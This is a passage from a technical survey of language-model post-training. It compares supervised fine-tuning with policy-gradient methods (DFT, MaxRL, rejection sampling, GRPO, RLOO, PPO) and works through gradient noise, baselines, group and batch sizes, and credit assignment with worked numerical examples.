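This sharpening can raise a benchmark score without improving reasoning. Wu and colleagues tested their models by sampling from the full distribution, so a model that spreads its probability widely scores lower because it occasionally samples odd tokens. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) suggests how large this effect could be. On a counting task, training a model merely to state some final answer, right or wrong, raised its sampled accuracy from 42.5% to 60.3%, but its accuracy when it always picked the most probable token fell from 67.3% to 63.7%. Some of DFT's advantage may also come from sharpening.

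Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) object in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* that nothing stops DFT from drifting away from the starting model. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions. The average score rose from 31.38 to 33.37 with SFT and fell to 29.19 with DFT. Their method, which adds a KL penalty towards the starting model, reached 42.03. With 100,000 questions, however, DFT scored 38.06 and SFT 35.71, so the damage depends on the amount of data. The penalty also requires a second copy of the model, which raised memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes in full fine-tuning.

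A low probability on a reference token can mean that the model has something to learn, or that the reference is wrong or is only one of many valid phrasings. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, write the size of the gradient on the correct logit as pᵅ(1 − p), where α = 0 gives SFT and α = 1 gives DFT. They argue that no fixed α suits both cases, so they vary it with how concentrated the model's prediction is. A controlled test in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization--Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) is consistent with this. DFT could outperform SFT when the examples were too hard for the amount of data available, but it had trouble fitting highly complex data.

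Another variant uses the same connection to reinforcement learning but arrives at nearly the opposite weighting. If the baseline is the pass rate p, a correct response has an advantage of 1 − p. In *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) weight the reference solution by this advantage, estimating p from two rollouts per prompt. On the planet question, DFT multiplies the supervised update by 0.1, while their method multiplies it by 0.9 on average. They concede that their formula is "not an algebraic identity". The true policy gradient would also multiply this term by p, because the model produces a correct response with probability p, and would add a second term for the wrong responses.

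Three Qwen3 models were trained on 10,000 multiple-choice questions with solutions written by a much larger model. For comparison, models trained with GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, received the same questions but learned from their own rollouts. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems.

| Model | SFT | Self-weighted SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
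| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.2 | 24.2 | 36.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.2 | 57.4 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.4 | 79.0 | 71.4 |

The weighting helped the two larger models a little. DFT and this method are both presented as derived from the policy gradient, so that connection evidently doesn't determine which examples should get more weight.

### From expected reward to log-likelihood

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* goes in the other direction and gives reinforcement learning the emphasis on unlikely successes that SFT already has. Its method, MaxRL, rests on a standard series for the logarithm of the pass rate:

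log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

The quantity (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k independent rollouts all fail. The first term equals p − 1, which has the same gradient as the expected reward p. In this sense, expected reward is a first-order approximation to log-likelihood. Differentiating the whole series gives

∇log p = [ 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … ] ∇p = (1/p) ∇p

At a pass rate of 0.5, the bracket is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Expected reward keeps only the first term, which is half of the total. At a pass rate of 0.01, the bracket is 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 + … = 100, so the first term is one hundredth of the total.

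MaxRL uses the estimator from the ImageNet test, which divides by the number of correct rollouts instead of the total, N. The paper proves that this estimate equals, on average, ∇p times the sum of the first N terms in the bracket. Extra rollouts therefore bring the objective closer to log-likelihood, as well as reducing noise.

With 16 rollouts and a pass rate of 0.5, about 8 are correct, so MaxRL divides by 8 where REINFORCE divides by 16, which doubles the update. At a pass rate of 0.01, 85% of groups have no correct rollout and produce no update. Most of the others have exactly one, and dividing by 1 instead of 16 makes the update 16 times as large. Averaged over all groups, MaxRL's update is 14.9 times REINFORCE's, well short of the 100 times that dividing by the pass rate would give.

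The next table compares four objectives, assuming a single correct one-token answer. RLOO and GRPO compare each rollout's reward with those of other rollouts for the same prompt. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the relative weight of each prompt.

| Objective | Weight on ∇p at pass rate 0.5 | Weight on ∇p at 0.01 | Push on correct logit at 0.5 | Push on correct logit at 0.01 |
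|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE and RLOO | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| GRPO, large groups | 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| MaxRL, 16 rollouts | 2 | 14.9 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Log-likelihood | 2 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.99 |

MaxRL's new divisor barely lowers the noise-to-signal ratio on hard prompts. At a pass rate of 0.01 with 16 rollouts and no baseline, the ratio is 5.7 for MaxRL and 6.2 for REINFORCE.

The ImageNet test was the first of four main experiments in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, all with 0/1 rewards. In the second, a small model learned to solve mazes drawn from a set of a million. MaxRL with 4 rollouts per maze beat RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128. In the third, a 360-million-parameter model trained for up to 50 passes over GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. RLOO and GRPO peaked after about 10 passes. MaxRL improved more slowly at first, but overtook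 them at around 30 passes and ended higher.

Two larger models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, were then trained on about 50,000 mathematics prompts, with 16 rollouts per prompt. MaxRL roughly matched or beat GRPO when the models had one attempt per problem. Its advantage was clearer in the chance of at least one success in many attempts, where GRPO needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times as many samples to match it. That matters most to a developer who can check answers automatically and keep the correct one. The derivation needs a reward of either 0 or 1, so it doesn't carry over directly to RLHF, where a reward model returns a continuous score.

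### Fine-tuning on the model's own successes

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning combines parts of both updates. The trainer samples several responses to each prompt, keeps the correct ones and runs ordinary SFT on them. The responses come from the model, as in reinforcement learning, but the loss is the supervised one.

With fresh samples, a 0/1 reward and no baseline, the first gradient step in rejection sampling is the same as REINFORCE's apart from a constant factor, because both give correct responses a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0. The updates differ after that because rejection sampling keeps training on the same responses, which came from an earlier version of the model. A policy gradient with a baseline also gives wrong responses a negative weight, which rejection sampling never does.

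How much each prompt counts in training depends on how many of its responses the trainer keeps. Keeping every correct response favours easy prompts, as maximizing expected reward does, while keeping the same number for each prompt comes closer to maximizing log-likelihood. Chaudhry kept every distinct correct response, and hard prompts supplied only 595 of the 7,961 responses in the mixed training set, though they made up 34 of its 100 prompts.

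Chaudhry's experiment compares rejection sampling with GRPO on the counting task, using the base version of Qwen3-4B. Rejection sampling drew all 192 responses per prompt from the starting model at once, while GRPO drew its rollouts from the current model over 300 steps. On the mixed prompts, each method had 19,200 samples. Rejection sampling scored 69.6% on the test problems, barely above the starting model's 67.3%. GRPO scored 78.8%, even though only rejection sampling had a search over learning rates and training lengths.

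A further run shows that outdated samples caused part of the gap. On a subset of 73 prompts that the starting model sometimes solved, GRPO led by 10.9 percentage points. Repeating the sampling from the updated model, for three rounds in all, reduced that lead by 3.2 points. The remaining 7.7 points could come from GRPO's use of wrong responses or from its much more frequent resampling, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

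The gap almost disappears with more frequent resampling. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) used a version called RAFT, which draws new responses from the current model in every iteration. RAFT++ also corrects for the responses becoming slightly outdated as the model changes within an iteration. The scores are averages over three mathematics benchmarks.

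| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

REINFORCE gave wrong responses a reward of −1 here and did worse than RAFT++ on both models, so making wrong responses less likely is not an advantage in itself. It may help later in training. RAFT improved faster than GRPO at first, but its output quickly lost variety, and GRPO overtook it. The two papers use different tasks, so comparing them cannot establish the cause, but together they suggest that much of rejection sampling's poor performance comes from sampling once and then training for a long time on those samples.

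Wu and colleagues also compared the methods, again with responses sampled only once. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GRPO scored 32.00, while training on the model's correct responses scored 23.97 with ordinary SFT and 35.43 with DFT. DFT's score is striking for a method that does no further sampling, but it comes from one small model. On the 7-billion-parameter version, DFT trained on the supplied solutions scored 68.2 on MATH-500, while Xiong and colleagues report 77.4 for RAFT and 81.3 for GRPO under similar test conditions. This comparison is rough because the training data and budgets differed, but it gives no reason to expect DFT to replace reinforcement learning.

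### Is SFT a special case of reinforcement learning?

Many papers describe supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as a special case of reinforcement learning, but they differ on which case. An appendix of *GFT* (2026) presents it as on-policy, while *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) classes it as off-policy, with a constant advantage of 1. Both are algebraically correct, because the SFT gradient can be written as an average over the model's samples with importance weights, or as an average over the dataset without them.

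The two sides have the same expected gradient at the current parameters, but this doesn't make SFT a method for maximising the reward in the formula. That reward is 1/π(y* | x) for the reference and 0 otherwise, so its average over the model's samples is always π(y* | x) × 1/π(y* | x) = 1, and training can't increase it. The supervised update has the form of a policy gradient only because the reward is recomputed with the current model after every step.

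The formula also requires the trainer to know the reference response y* in advance, since the reward is computed from it, and a trainer who knows y* has no need to sample. Without y*, the model would have to find the response by itself, which would take about 38,000 rollouts on average for the 100-token response in the previous section. Wen and colleagues' comparison has the same asymmetry, because SFT received solutions from a larger model and GRPO did not.

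Lv and colleagues claim that SFT and reinforcement learning optimise the same objective, which is the expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the demonstrations. Its gradient has one term that uses samples from the model and another that uses responses from the dataset. This shows that a trainer can sensibly add the two updates, but the dataset remains a separate source of information.

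SFT also lacks negative weights. It lowers the probability of alternatives to the reference only according to how probable they currently are, whereas a policy gradient with a baseline can specifically lower the probability of a bad response the model has just produced. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) call SFT a special case of policy gradient methods. Their own method limits how far each supervised update can move the model, but they say it is not a policy-gradient method, partly because it learns from a fixed dataset instead of the model's own samples.

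Finally, two updates can have the same average but very different amounts of noise. If a trainer estimated the supervised gradient for the planet question from one rollout, the noise-to-signal ratio would be 9, the same as for REINFORCE with a 0/1 reward. SFT avoids this noise because it computes the average directly from the label.

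## Measuring and reducing sampling noise

The noise-to-signal ratio of 9 on the planet question came from a formula that requires the pass rate and assumes a single correct answer. For a real model, the trainer has to estimate the same gradient several times and measure how much the estimates vary.

### Repeating the estimate

Freeze the model, fix a set of prompts, and compute gradients without taking any steps:

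1. Sample responses to all the prompts, score them and compute the gradient estimate.
2. Repeat with fresh responses to the same prompts, for K estimates g₁ to g_K in all.
3. Take their average ḡ, and compute the variance V = Σₖ ‖gₖ − ḡ‖² / (K − 1).
4. Estimate the squared length of the true gradient as ‖ḡ‖² − V/K.
5. Divide V by the result of step 4.

Step 4 subtracts V/K because the average of K noisy estimates is still noisy, and noise makes a vector longer. At a pass rate of 1%, where the true ratio for one rollout is 99, the average of 16 single-rollout estimates has a squared length about 7.2 times the true value. Without the correction, the measured ratio would be about 14 instead of 99. If step 4 gives a number near or below zero, K is too small.

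This procedure measures only the noise from sampling responses. Drawing new prompts as well as new responses at every repeat also includes the noise from the choice of prompts. The total variance is the sum of these two parts, so subtracting the first measurement from the second, with both averaged over several sets of prompts, gives the prompt noise. Dividing both parts by the squared length of the gradient over the whole prompt collection puts them on the same scale. For SFT, the first measurement is zero when dropout is switched off, so all the noise appears in the second.

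Reliable measurements take many samples. In *GradAlign* (2026), the correlation between two independent estimates of the similarity between policy gradients was 0.30 with 32 responses per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, warn that a modest number of rollouts can give a misleading noise-to-signal ratio. They calculated the exact ratio for simple control problems and found that it usually rises as the policy approaches the best one, so a measurement from early in training may not hold later. Memory is another constraint, since each gradient is as large as the model. *VL Norm* (2025) avoids this problem by examining single layers. For 128 responses to one mathematics question, the squared deviation from the mean gradient grew roughly in proportion to response length.

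Another method needs less computation because it uses only the lengths of gradients. On average, a gradient from a batch of B samples has squared length ‖G‖² + S/B, where G is the true gradient and S is the variance of one sample. Measuring at two batch sizes gives two equations, which can be solved for ‖G‖² and S. On the planet question, the average squared length is 0.122 with one rollout and 0.0191 with 16, so S = 0.110 and ‖G‖² = 0.0122. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) applies this method to initial training on text, using batch sizes of 1 and 64 and averaging over 4,096 batches.

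The ratio S/‖G‖² is the gradient noise scale, the batch size at which noise and signal are equal. It is 9 rollouts for the planet question. Lyu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LIBRA*, describe it as an approximation to the critical batch size, beyond which larger batches save few training steps. However, *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites evidence that the noise scale can be orders of magnitude smaller than the critical batch size measured directly.

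### Subtracting a baseline

The simplest way to reduce response noise is to subtract a number b, the baseline, from every reward. The average score vector is zero, as the earlier derivation for the KL penalty showed, so this leaves the expected gradient unchanged:

E[ b ∇log π(y | x) ] = b E[ ∇log π(y | x) ] = 0

The proof holds even if b differs from prompt to prompt. It fails if b depends on the sampled response, because b can then no longer be factored out of the average.

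On the planet question, the mean reward is 0.1. With that as the baseline, "Jupiter" has an advantage of 0.9 and each wrong answer has −0.1, so failed rollouts now produce an update too. The noise-to-signal ratio falls from 9 to about 7.5. Write s for the score vector. The average squared length of the estimate is E[ (r − b)² ‖s‖² ], and setting its derivative with respect to b to zero gives the best constant:

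b* = E[ r ‖s‖² ] / E[ ‖s‖² ]

Both *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) and *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) derive this formula. It averages the rewards, giving more weight to responses with longer score vectors. The squared lengths for Jupiter, Saturn, Neptune and Mars are 1.22, 0.22, 1.02 and 1.22. Saturn makes up 60% of the samples but has a short score vector, so its reward of 0 gets less weight than in the plain mean. The best baseline is therefore about 0.21, which lowers the ratio to about 6.9.

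When there are only two possible answers, the mean reward can be a bad baseline. Rewarding the correct answer and penalizing the wrong one both raise the correct answer's logit relative to the other. If the model answers correctly with probability p, a baseline of 1 − p makes the two updates identical, which removes the sampling noise. For example, at p = 0.1 the baseline is 0.9. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a correct answer pushes the correct logit by 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and a wrong answer pushes it by −0.9 × −0.1 = 0.09.

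| Pass rate, two answers | Ratio with no baseline | Ratio with the mean reward | Ratio with 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 7.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 7.1 | 0 |

At a pass rate of 0.9, subtracting the mean makes the estimate 64 times as noisy as subtracting nothing. So using the mean reward as the baseline does not always minimise variance, although Xu and Ding, among many others, say it does. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) state in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* that it does so only if the reward is uncorrelated with the squared length of the score vector.

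That condition is more plausible for long responses, and *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a statistical test supporting a similar one. It can still fail if wrong responses tend to be longer. Computing b* exactly is impractical because it requires a separate gradient length for every response, so *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* assumes that squared gradient length grows with the number of tokens and weights each reward by response length. If half the responses are correct and have 500 tokens each, while the wrong ones have 1,500, this baseline is 0.25 instead of 0.5.

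Baselines help least on hard prompts. If all score vectors had the same length, subtracting the mean from a 0/1 reward would multiply the average squared length of the gradient estimate by 1 − p, where p is the pass rate. This would reduce it by 90% at a pass rate of 90%, but by only 1% at a pass rate of 1%.

Baselines help most when rewards have an arbitrary offset, as they do in RLHF. With the graded rewards from the planet example, subtracting the mean of 0.38 lowers the ratio from about 21 to 9.6, and subtracting the best constant, 0.37, is barely better. Adding 100 to every reward raises the ratio to about 870,000, but subtracting the new mean of 100.38 brings it back to 9.6.

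### Baselines from a group of eight

The trainer has to estimate the mean reward for a prompt. PPO uses a critic, while RLOO ("REINFORCE leave-one-out") and GRPO use the rewards of the group of responses to that prompt. For example, if two of eight responses are correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.

| | Each correct response | Each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward of the other seven | 1/7 = 0.143 | 2/7 = 0.286 |
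| RLOO advantage | 0.857 | −0.286 |
| Reward minus the mean of all eight | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO advantage, after dividing by 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 |

RLOO leaves each response out of its own baseline, which satisfies the condition in the proof. A baseline that averages all eight rewards violates the condition because it includes the response's own reward. This only shrinks every advantage by the same factor, 7/8 here, which a slightly higher learning rate offsets.

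GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.433 in this example. If the standard deviation were a fixed number for each prompt, the division would scale signal and noise equally and leave that prompt's ratio as it was. Its main effect is on the balance between prompts. A group with four correct responses out of eight has a standard deviation of 0.5, so its update doubles, while a group with one correct response has 0.33 and its update triples. Because the group itself supplies the standard deviation, the multiplier for a prompt also varies from one draw to the next. In RLHF the division has a practical benefit, since multiplying every reward by 10 no longer changes the update. (If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, a problem for a later section.)

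A baseline can also come from earlier rollouts. Xu and Ding keep a running estimate of each prompt's pass rate and discount old results faster when the policy has changed more. The estimate predates the current response, so the gradient stays unbiased with only one rollout per prompt. Across five hard mathematics benchmarks, their model scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher than when trained with GRPO. Their method also changes how the trainer normalises advantages and selects prompts, so the baseline may not account for the whole gain.

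### How many responses per prompt

In March 2026, Zhou and colleagues showed that the RLOO estimate is a U-statistic, a standard type of average over all pairs in a sample. (They call it a GRPO-type estimate, having left out the division by the standard deviation.) Each pair of responses i and j contributes

½ (sᵢ − sⱼ)(rᵢ − rⱼ)

where s is a score vector and r is a reward. The pair moves the model towards the response with the higher reward and away from the other. In the group of eight above, 12 of the 28 pairs combine a correct response with a wrong one, and the other 16 contribute nothing.

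Statisticians have known how to break down the error of a U-statistic since the 1940s. For B prompts with G responses each, the mean squared error of the gradient is

c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG(G − 1))

in the exact form that Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, give. The first term is the noise from the choice of prompts. The second is the response noise that would remain if the trainer knew each prompt's true mean reward. The third is the extra cost of estimating that mean from the group.

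Zhou and colleagues measured the total error on 500 arithmetic questions for three versions of a half-billion-parameter model. They compared no baseline, the leave-one-out baseline, and an "oracle" that used the true mean reward, with groups of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. The error was largest without a baseline in every case. The leave-one-out error was close to the oracle's with groups of 8 and almost indistinguishable from it with groups of 32 or 64. The gap shrinks because, according to the formula, estimating the mean adds about 1/(G − 1) to the response noise when c₃ and c₂ are nearly equal, as Gong and colleagues found on five datasets. The increase is 33% with 4 responses, 14% with 8 and 3% with 32.

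Larger groups are always more accurate if the number of prompts stays the same. The harder decision is how to divide a fixed number of rollouts, N = BG, since more responses per prompt then means fewer prompts. Multiplying the error by N gives c₁G + c₂ + c₃/(G − 1), which is smallest at

G* = 1 + √(c₃/c₁)

Gong and colleagues measured the ratio c₃/c₁ after 150 training steps, using only the last four of the model's 28 blocks. The last four columns below follow from their measurements and the formulas.

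| Dataset | c₃/c₁ | Best group size | Error with 2, relative to best | With 8 | With 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base conversion | 7.0 | 3.6 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 5.20 |
| Decimal arithmetic | 28 | 6.3 | 1.47 | 1.01 | 2.34 |
| Prime factorisation | 41 | 7.4 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.87 |
| GSM8K | 291 | 18 | 1.73 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| DAPO-Math-17k | 507 | 24 | 1.78 | 1.06 | 1.04 |

Groups of 8 come within 20% of the lowest error on every dataset. On the two collections of ordinary mathematics problems, group sizes from 8 to 64 give nearly the same error, because c₂ is by far the largest component and doesn't depend on group size. With one response per prompt and a known mean reward, response noise would be about 316 times the prompt noise on GSM8K and 545 times on DAPO-Math-17k. Response noise, which SFT doesn't have, therefore accounts for nearly all the noise in these policy gradients. SFT's noise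 isn't the same as c₁, though, because its gradients come from reference responses, which may vary more or less between prompts.

The effect of group size on accuracy was hard to detect, as expected from such a flat curve. When Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with 1,024 rollouts per step, groups of 32 did best at nearly every checkpoint, but most differences were not statistically significant over five runs. On MATH, a harder set of problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored between 74.9% and 78.2% across all group sizes and budgets. The best size was 64 for the two smaller budgets and 128 for the largest, with one run per setting.

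The best group size also changes during training, so Gong and colleagues re-estimate it at intervals. Their method draws a separate pilot sample at steps 0, 25 and 50 and then every 50 steps, estimates c₁ and c₃, and sets the group size for the steps that follow. Because c₁ is small and its estimate is noisy, dividing by it can give a group size that is far too large. They therefore choose the size that minimises an upper estimate of the error instead of the error itself. This gave a lower average error than two simpler estimators in 27 of 30 pilot designs, and the full procedure added 7% to 10% to training time.

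Training results also favoured the adaptive method, by less. The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B on ten mathematics benchmarks.

| Group size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 40.8 | 43.7 | 44.2 | 41.4 | 44.5 | 45.1 |

Groups of 32 scored about three points below groups of 16 and 64. Nothing in the theory predicts this, and it is probably chance. The adaptive method's lead over the best fixed size was only 0.7 points, so it could be chance too. The results on GSM8K and the synthetic tasks are better evidence because they are averaged over five runs, and the adaptive method was generally the most accurate on those tasks.

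The analysis above assumes that the group has to supply the baseline. If a good baseline comes from elsewhere, the c₃ term disappears and the error for a fixed budget is lowest with one response per prompt. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) proves this and confirms it on a 7-billion-parameter model, where eight responses per prompt gave a noisier gradient than one. The gap was larger when the prompts came from several subjects, as expected if using fewer prompts leaves more prompt noise in the gradient. Compared with the best group size, a perfect running baseline would reduce the error by about 10% on the GSM8K figures above and by 38% on base conversion.

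The number of rollouts can also vary between prompts in a batch. Nguyen and colleagues derive a gradient variance for RLOO proportional to p(1 − p)/(n − 1), where p is the prompt's pass rate and n is its number of rollouts. For a fixed total number of rollouts, the variance summed over the batch is lowest when n − 1 is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which gives a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 about 1.7 times as many rollouts as one with 0.1. This lowers the noise of the whole batch by giving fewer rollouts to hard prompts, whose signal is the hardest to detect.

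### Batch size in reinforcement learning

Whatever the group size, putting more prompts in each batch can reduce both kinds of noise. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) reports two sweeps that tested how far this helps, both with one gradient step per batch of rollouts. One used PPO with a single response per prompt and batches of 256 to 4,096. The other used GRPO with verifiable rewards on a 30-billion-parameter model, with eight responses to each of 64 to 4,096 prompts.

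They recorded the length of the gradient at each batch size. On logarithmic axes, a plot of length against batch size would have a slope of 0 if the gradient were pure signal and −0.5 if it were pure noise, because each doubling of the batch divides the length of the noise by √2. PPO's slope was −0.471 over batches of 256 to 2,048, and GRPO's was −0.468 over 64 to 1,024 prompts. In both sweeps, most of the length of a typical gradient was therefore noise, even after averaging over hundreds or thousands of responses.

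Gradient length is too indirect a measure to show how much noise there was. Under the formula ‖G‖² + S/B, PPO's slope implies a noise-to-signal ratio of roughly 13,000 for one response, or about 6.6 for a batch of 2,048. But when the batch doubled to 4,096, the length fell by only 9.5%, which implies a ratio of about 1,200 for one response. The formula assumes that every run has the same true gradient and noise, but these runs had different learning rates and followed different paths.

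The learning curves support the same general conclusion. Li and colleagues raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, the usual rule for Adam-type optimisers. GRPO runs with 64 to 1,024 prompts per batch then made similar progress per response, so doubling the batch halved the number of steps without wasting rollouts. Larger batches were less efficient, and the effect on training time was considerable. These are the costs of reaching 77% on two mathematics competitions with the same hardware:

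| Prompts per batch | Learning rate | Responses used | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | reference | 122,880 | 11.9 |
| 256 | scaled up | 122,880 | 9.5 |
| 256 | left at reference | 204,800 | 16.9 |
| 1,024 | scaled up | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 2,048 | scaled up | 196,610 | 14.7 |

Training time falls at first because the hardware generates many responses at once more efficiently than a few. Without the higher learning rate, doubling the batch made training slower, because a less noisy gradient saves time only if the trainer takes larger steps.

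Li and colleagues also compared 128 prompts with 8 responses each against 64 prompts with 16 each. Progress was similar, and it was still similar when they doubled the number of prompts in both settings. This fits the flat error curves for ordinary mathematics problems in the previous table on group size.

### The comparison with SFT

There appears to be no published SFT counterpart to this sweep. Most measurements of noise in supervised training come from pretraining. *OpenGNS* (2026), for example, reports noise scales of up to a million tokens for GPT models, rising as the loss falls. Supervised gradients can therefore also be very noisy, with all of the noise coming from which text is sampled. These figures count tokens of general text, so they don't apply to fine-tuning on prompts and responses.

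O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, varied the SFT batch size from 8 to 64 examples, but they measured loss, not gradient noise. In most of their runs they trained small added matrices (LoRA) instead of the full model. The best learning rate rose by about 17% per doubling of the batch size for the smaller Qwen models and not at all for Llama, whereas the square-root rule would give 41%. This could mean that noise limits SFT less, but the learning rates they tried were about a factor of three apart, which is too far apart to settle the question.

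Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest to a matched measurement in *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on the same mathematics problems with SFT and with GRPO, and tracked the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio, the inverse of the ratio used here. The signal-to-noise ratio was much lower with GRPO throughout training. They attribute the gap to GRPO's single reward per response and to the way GRPO reweights and clips its updates. Their measure combines prompt noise and response noise, so it can't separate the two contributions, and the comparison covers only one small model.

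The same experiments show that the noise can make an optimiser fail. Muon, a recent alternative to AdamW, rescales each update so that its weak directions become as large as its strong ones. In a noisy gradient, many of the weak directions are noise. When the model was trained with GRPO, its accuracy rose steadily under AdamW but fell to almost zero under Muon.

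## Dividing one delayed reward among many tokens

SFT has a target for every token, while REINFORCE multiplies the score vector of every token in a rollout by the same final reward, regardless of which tokens contributed to it. Working out which tokens contributed is the credit assignment problem. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) attributes this problem to the long delay between an action and its effect on the reward.

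SFT avoids this problem because each token has its own target, and unimportant tokens add no sampling noise to the gradient. But its loss gives no extra weight to the step on which the answer depends, and it trains the model to copy the reference's wording even where other words would do.

### One deciding token in a thousand

Suppose a model writes a 1,000-token solution to a mathematics problem, choosing at every position between two equally likely tokens. The 400th token is a plus or a minus sign, and the answer is right only if it is a plus. The other 999 choices affect only the wording, so the pass rate is 0.5. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

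At each position, the score vector is (0.5, −0.5) if the model samples the first token and (−0.5, 0.5) if it samples the second. If plus is the first token, the estimate at position 400 is (0.5, −0.5) when the model samples plus and zero when it samples minus, which averages to (0.25, −0.25). At the other positions, a rewarded rollout raises the probability of whichever word the model sampled. Each of the two words appears in half of the rewarded rollouts, so these updates average to zero over many rollouts. They don't cancel within a single rewarded rollout, where each of the 999 irrelevant choices gets as large an update as the choice of sign.

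The squared length of the true gradient is 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. The sign contributes a variance of 0.125 and every other position contributes 0.25, so the total variance is about 250. The noise-to-signal ratio is therefore 1,999, compared with 1 for a response containing only the sign. Subtracting the mean reward removes the noise at the sign and halves it elsewhere, lowering the ratio to 999.

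In a real model, all positions share the same parameters, but the noise still adds up. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general argument. Whatever the preceding text, a sampled token's score vector averages to zero, so the score vectors at different positions are uncorrelated and their average squared lengths add. If the reward lies between 0 and 1 and each token's score vector has an average squared length of at most C, the variance for T tokens is at most CT. This is only an upper bound, but in two simulated control tasks, GRPO's noise-to-signal ratio grew nearly in proportion to episode length. When Wei and colleagues lengthened the episodes from 5 actions to 200, the ratio rose from 13 to 533 in Pendulum, where the policy swings up a pole, and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah, where it makes a simulated figure run.

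Real solutions have more than one important token, but the example is less extreme than it looks. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) estimated a model's chance of solving a mathematics problem after each reasoning step and found that most steps hardly changed it.

### The critic and generalised advantage estimation

A critic predicts the final reward from sₜ, the prompt and the tokens generated so far. In PPO it is usually a copy of the language model modified to output a single number. It learns by regression, minimizing the squared difference between its prediction at each position and the rollout's final reward. With a 0/1 reward, the ideal prediction V(sₜ) is the probability that the model will finish correctly from sₜ.

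In the example, an ideal critic predicts 0.5 until the model writes the sign, then 1 after a plus or 0 after a minus. The jump shows which token decided the outcome. To use such jumps, the trainer computes the temporal-difference error at each token:

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward that arrives at token t, which is zero before the last token if there is no KL penalty, and V is zero after the end of the response. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) then gives token t the advantage

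Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

where λ lies between 0 and 1. (The full formula includes a discount factor, which language-model training usually sets to 1.)

At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is the final reward minus V(sₜ), so the critic serves only as a baseline that changes from token to token. At λ = 0, the advantage of every token but the last is the change in the critic's prediction, and the calculation doesn't use the final reward. Intermediate values of λ mix predictions from different distances ahead, about 20 tokens on average at λ = 0.95.

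The next table gives the noise-to-signal ratio in the example for an ideal critic and for a useless one that always predicts 0.5.

| λ | Ideal critic | Critic that always predicts 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 399 | 999 |
| 0.99 | 49 | 8.7 million |
| 0.95 | 9.3 | about 5 × 10²⁷ |
| 0 | 0 | no signal at all |

With an ideal critic, the tokens after the sign get an advantage of zero because the outcome is already certain. Lowering λ also removes the noise from the tokens before the sign. With the useless critic, λ = 1 does no harm, since subtracting 0.5 everywhere is the same as subtracting the mean reward. When λ is below 1, however, the reward shrinks by a factor of λ for each token between it and the token being credited. At λ = 0.95, the sign, 600 tokens before the end, gets about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the advantage it would get at λ = 1, while the last few words get nearly all of theirs.

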